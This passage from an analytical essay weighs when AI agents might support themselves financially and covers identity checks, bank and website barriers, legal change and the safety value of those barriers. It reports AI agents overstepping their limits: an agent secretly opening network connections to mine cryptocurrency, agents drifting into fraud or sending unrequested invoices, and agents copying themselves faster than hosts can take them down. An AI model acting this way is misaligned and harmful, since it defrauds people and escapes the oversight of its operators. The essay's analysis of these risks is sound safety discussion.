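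The AI agents could not easily seek new donors because, as Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, they were working under a strict rule against unsolicited outreach to people. Twelve people had donated by then. Neither greater skill nor legal identity would have let a model honestly get around that rule. Too much changed between the two campaigns to conclude that skill is worthless, and donations differ from payment for work. But the drop suggests that an interested audience helped these agents more than a year of progress in AI did.

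### Is identity or judgement the bottleneck?

a16z crypto, the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks the bottleneck is no longer intelligence but identity, according to BeInCrypto's *The AI Agent Economy Has an Identity Bottleneck*. Its argument is that AI agents can already do tasks and move money, but have no standard way to prove who they are or what they may do. Coinbase's Brian Armstrong makes a similar argument about bank accounts. Xu adds that setting up a company does not solve the problem, because the AI agent still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

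There is good evidence for this view. On Upwork, an AI agent can do the work, but a human has to accept the contract. Large companies may face a similar obstacle. Blycha and colleagues cite a Capgemini survey in which only 2% of 1,500 large organisations had fully scaled up their use of AI agents. They warn that a legal department may be unable to approve an agent if nobody can say who is responsible for its actions. But a company might also hold back because its AI agents make too many mistakes.

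Crypto offers a partial test of the identity argument. If identity were the main obstacle, AI agents should earn much more once they have wallets that require no identity checks. Such wallets have been available for some time, yet the median seller in Coinbase's directory had earned less than $4 in total. The test is imperfect because moving to crypto also removes most of the customers. Still, the low earnings are some evidence against the argument made by a16z crypto and Armstrong, who both have money in crypto and recommend this route.

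Others think skill, and judgement in particular, will be the last requirement to be met. Progress on well-defined tasks is very fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the nonprofit evaluator METR, measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans. It reports that the length of task AI models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, on mostly software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

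Judgement is improving less evenly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The article explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works well when a computer can check the result but is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear.

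Running a business involves some work that can be checked quickly and some that can't. A computer can test whether a checkout page works, but an AI agent may not learn for months whether it chose the right product or annoyed its future customers. Saul understood the app's code well enough, but showed poor judgement in deciding to pay people to become its customers.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do even in technical work. He compared estimates extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If his comparison is right, an operator should expect much less from an AI agent in a messy business than its benchmark scores suggest.

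However, an AI agent doesn't need to do frontier research to support itself. Qu and colleagues accept that running costs may currently exceed revenue, but point out that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow kind of work, or only some of the time. They cite a LinkedIn post about an AI agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run. Running it continuously for a week would cost $168, leaving $32 of the $200. The threshold for breaking even could therefore be quite low, although the two figures describe different systems and the first is only one person's account.

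### People who lend their names

Perhaps the barriers cause little delay, because a person or company will nearly always supply the required documents. A speaker in Stripe's *Auth for the agentic era* dislikes the phrase "autonomous agents" because, the speaker says, such agents typically work on behalf of an organisation. That organisation already has a bank account and a tax number, and it can form another company through a service like Meow in about fifteen minutes.

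Operators have good reason to help, since they get the profit. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the money if an AI agent makes copies of itself. Each copy could keep all its earnings, all the copies could share a wallet with the developer, or each could keep its own wallet and send the developer part of any surplus. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear sooner.

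This view is most convincing for an AI agent that uses its operator's accounts or works for a company that people control. If such an agent could reliably make $85 on a $200 repair, many people would be willing to open an account for it. But those people would own the money and could shut the agent down, so their help would not make the agent a legal owner, and few of them would have a reason to give it a wallet they couldn't open.

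People who lend an agent their name also take on risk. Wells Fargo now makes customers responsible for what their AI agents do, and FinTech Weekly reports that Meta restricted its employees' use of OpenClaw, an AI agent program for individuals, after one agent deleted emails in bulk. Fewer people will lend their names as such incidents become more common. An operator's name also doesn't get an agent past a filter that rejects all software.

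### Barriers that grow as AI agents improve

Better AI agents may cause banks and websites to put up more barriers, so the dates for skill and for the barriers may not be independent, although the three views above treat them that way. Banks had little reason to write rules for AI agents that could not operate an account, and they began restricting agents once customers were using them. Blycha and colleagues quote a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who said there are "no agreed standards yet for how a bank verifies an agent".

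Websites are responding too. Cloudflare acknowledges in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* that a determined attacker will always get through. Its new detection engine therefore tries to deter attackers by making access too slow and expensive to be worth the effort. Cloudflare is selling this product, but the approach makes sense.

Suppose an AI agent spends 50 cents on each attempt to post an advert, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. A successful post then costs $10. If a new filter reduces the success rate to one in 200, the cost rises to $100, which is more than the $85 profit on the repair. A cheaper or more skilled model could bring the cost down again, at least until another filter raises it.

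In the worked example, suppose AI agents became profitable in 2027 instead of 2028, and so many appeared that banks delayed both kinds of company account by two years. The overall date would move from 2030 to 2032, so faster AI progress would have delayed this arrangement.

More capable agents could also lead websites to lower their barriers. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes visits in which a person and an AI agent take turns, and says that website owners need to know what the visitor intends so they don't block visits they want. A shop that loses sales by blocking AI agents has a reason to let them in. Greater capability probably raises the barriers when it brings more spam and fraud, and lowers them when it brings reliability and paying customers. The direction is therefore hard to predict and may differ between a forum and a shop.

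### How quickly do laws and banks change?

Changes in law have usually taken years. Wyoming passed the first US law for limited liability companies (LLCs) in 1977, but few businesses used the form until the IRS ruled in 1988 that an LLC could be taxed like a partnership. Every state had an LLC law by about 1997. The law on electronic signatures changed faster because businesses everywhere wanted them. Utah passed the first digital signature law in 1995, and Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in 2000.

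If METR's trend continued for just five years, the length of task that models can complete would double more than 16 times. The trend may well slow down, but even at a quarter of the pace, task length would grow more than sixteenfold. A new legal status that started in one state and spread as slowly as the LLC did would almost certainly arrive after models had the skill to use it.

Bank regulation is also slow. The US Treasury first asked for comments on a rule about companies' beneficial owners in 2012, and banks had to comply from 2018. But banks and websites can change their own policies within weeks. Upwork opened a trial for outside AI agents in July 2026, and several large banks restricted them in the same year. The slow process applies mainly to rules about who can be a customer or an owner. Companies mostly decide for themselves whether an AI agent can log in for an existing customer,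 so that barrier could disappear or return between one model release and the next.

### AI agents that ignore the law

An AI agent that breaks the law has to meet fewer conditions to earn and hold income. It can use a stolen identity instead of waiting for a legal one, and it can make money from fraud without an enforceable contract. But it has to avoid being caught and shut down.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, studied whether AI agents could make money, buy computing power, copy themselves and adapt when a plan failed. In 2023 they gave four agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, 12 tasks that should be easier than surviving independently. These included creating a Bitcoin wallet and tricking a student, who had consented to the test, into giving up a password.

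The AI agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the password test, one agent researched a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from able to survive alone, but that their tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models.

In 2024, METR, which grew out of the team that ran those tests, reconsidered where self-sustaining AI agents might find revenue. It saw crime, including online fraud, as a plausible source and found no decisive obstacle. METR was analyzing what might be possible with more capable models, not reporting that agents had done it.

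Qu and colleagues have since argued that an AI agent might turn to crime without anyone planning it. An agent that keeps adjusting its methods to earn more could find that spam or phishing pays better than honest work. They think training models to respect legal and ethical limits would reduce this risk but not remove it. The Qwen agent's unrequested invoices in Bottleneck Labs' trial look like a small example of this kind of drift.

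Such an AI agent could protect itself by making copies on different servers. Qu and colleagues express the condition for survival as

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ is the rate at which working copies appear and $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$ is the rate at which others remove them. If the AI agent starts three copies a week and hosting companies shut down two, the group grows. If they shut down four, it eventually dies out.

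The AI agent would also need a model that nobody could switch off. The developer of a commercial model could cut off its access, so it would probably have to run a freely downloadable one, which is likely to be less capable. It would also need to spend some of its proceeds on computing power without losing them at an exchange or having an issuer freeze them. A more skilled agent would find many of these obstacles easier to overcome, so skill probably determines when a criminal AI agent can support itself. That could happen well before an honest one can open a bank account in its own name.

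### The safety case for keeping the barriers

The barriers give people a chance to intervene. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that banks are useful control points because they can stop suspicious payments and often reverse mistakes, and that much of crypto lacks such control points.

Marino and Juels list several incidents. An AI agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to give someone $100 worth of cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending $100,000. Researchers at Alibaba found that an AI agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. A bank might have stopped or reversed the two payments, but bank controls would not have prevented the mining.

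AI agents trading with one another could also cause a financial crisis faster than people could react. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, compare this with the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices. They suggest keeping the agents' economy partly separate from the human one, since complete separation would make the agents useless to people. For example, agents could have their own currency, with controls on how they exchange it for ordinary money.

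They also note that practical difficulties in paying across the boundary could create some separation without anyone planning it. The barriers to bank accounts may already be doing this. Removing them would be hard to undo, because no single company or government could restore the separation.

Hadfield and Koh describe an even worse outcome in an economic model where machines can produce either goods for people or more machines, and some machines copy themselves faster than they should. If buyers can't tell these from normal machines, the fast-copying machines eventually take over all production, and nothing is left for people to consume. The result depends on strong assumptions, but it is a reason to want a reliable way to tell AI agents apart before they can accumulate resources.

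The usual reply is that barriers burden only honest agents. Tenner, for example, gained nothing by admitting it was an AI. Qu and colleagues argue that regulation may reduce the number of law-abiding AI agents but cannot eliminate anonymous ones. Barriers might even make matters worse, because if banks refuse honest AI agents, some operators will move them to crypto, where Marino and Juels think they are hardest to control.

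Barriers can limit the number of dishonest AI agents, though this reply is right that they won't stop every one. Every host that verifies its customers and every exchange that checks identity makes it harder for copies to appear faster than hosts remove them. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that central control affects how common such agents are, but warn that even a few could do serious harm.

Some of these barriers are also easier to justify than others. Requiring a named person to answer for each account places little burden on an honest operator and gives investigators someone to find. A filter that blocks all software can shut an honest operator out of a whole line of business without revealing who is responsible for the blocked traffic. Websites could relax such filters for AI agents with a traceable operator while banks kept their identity rules. Qu and colleagues suggest a similar approach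 to assets, in which authorities could freeze an AI agent's funds and the people who deployed it or profited from it would remain liable.
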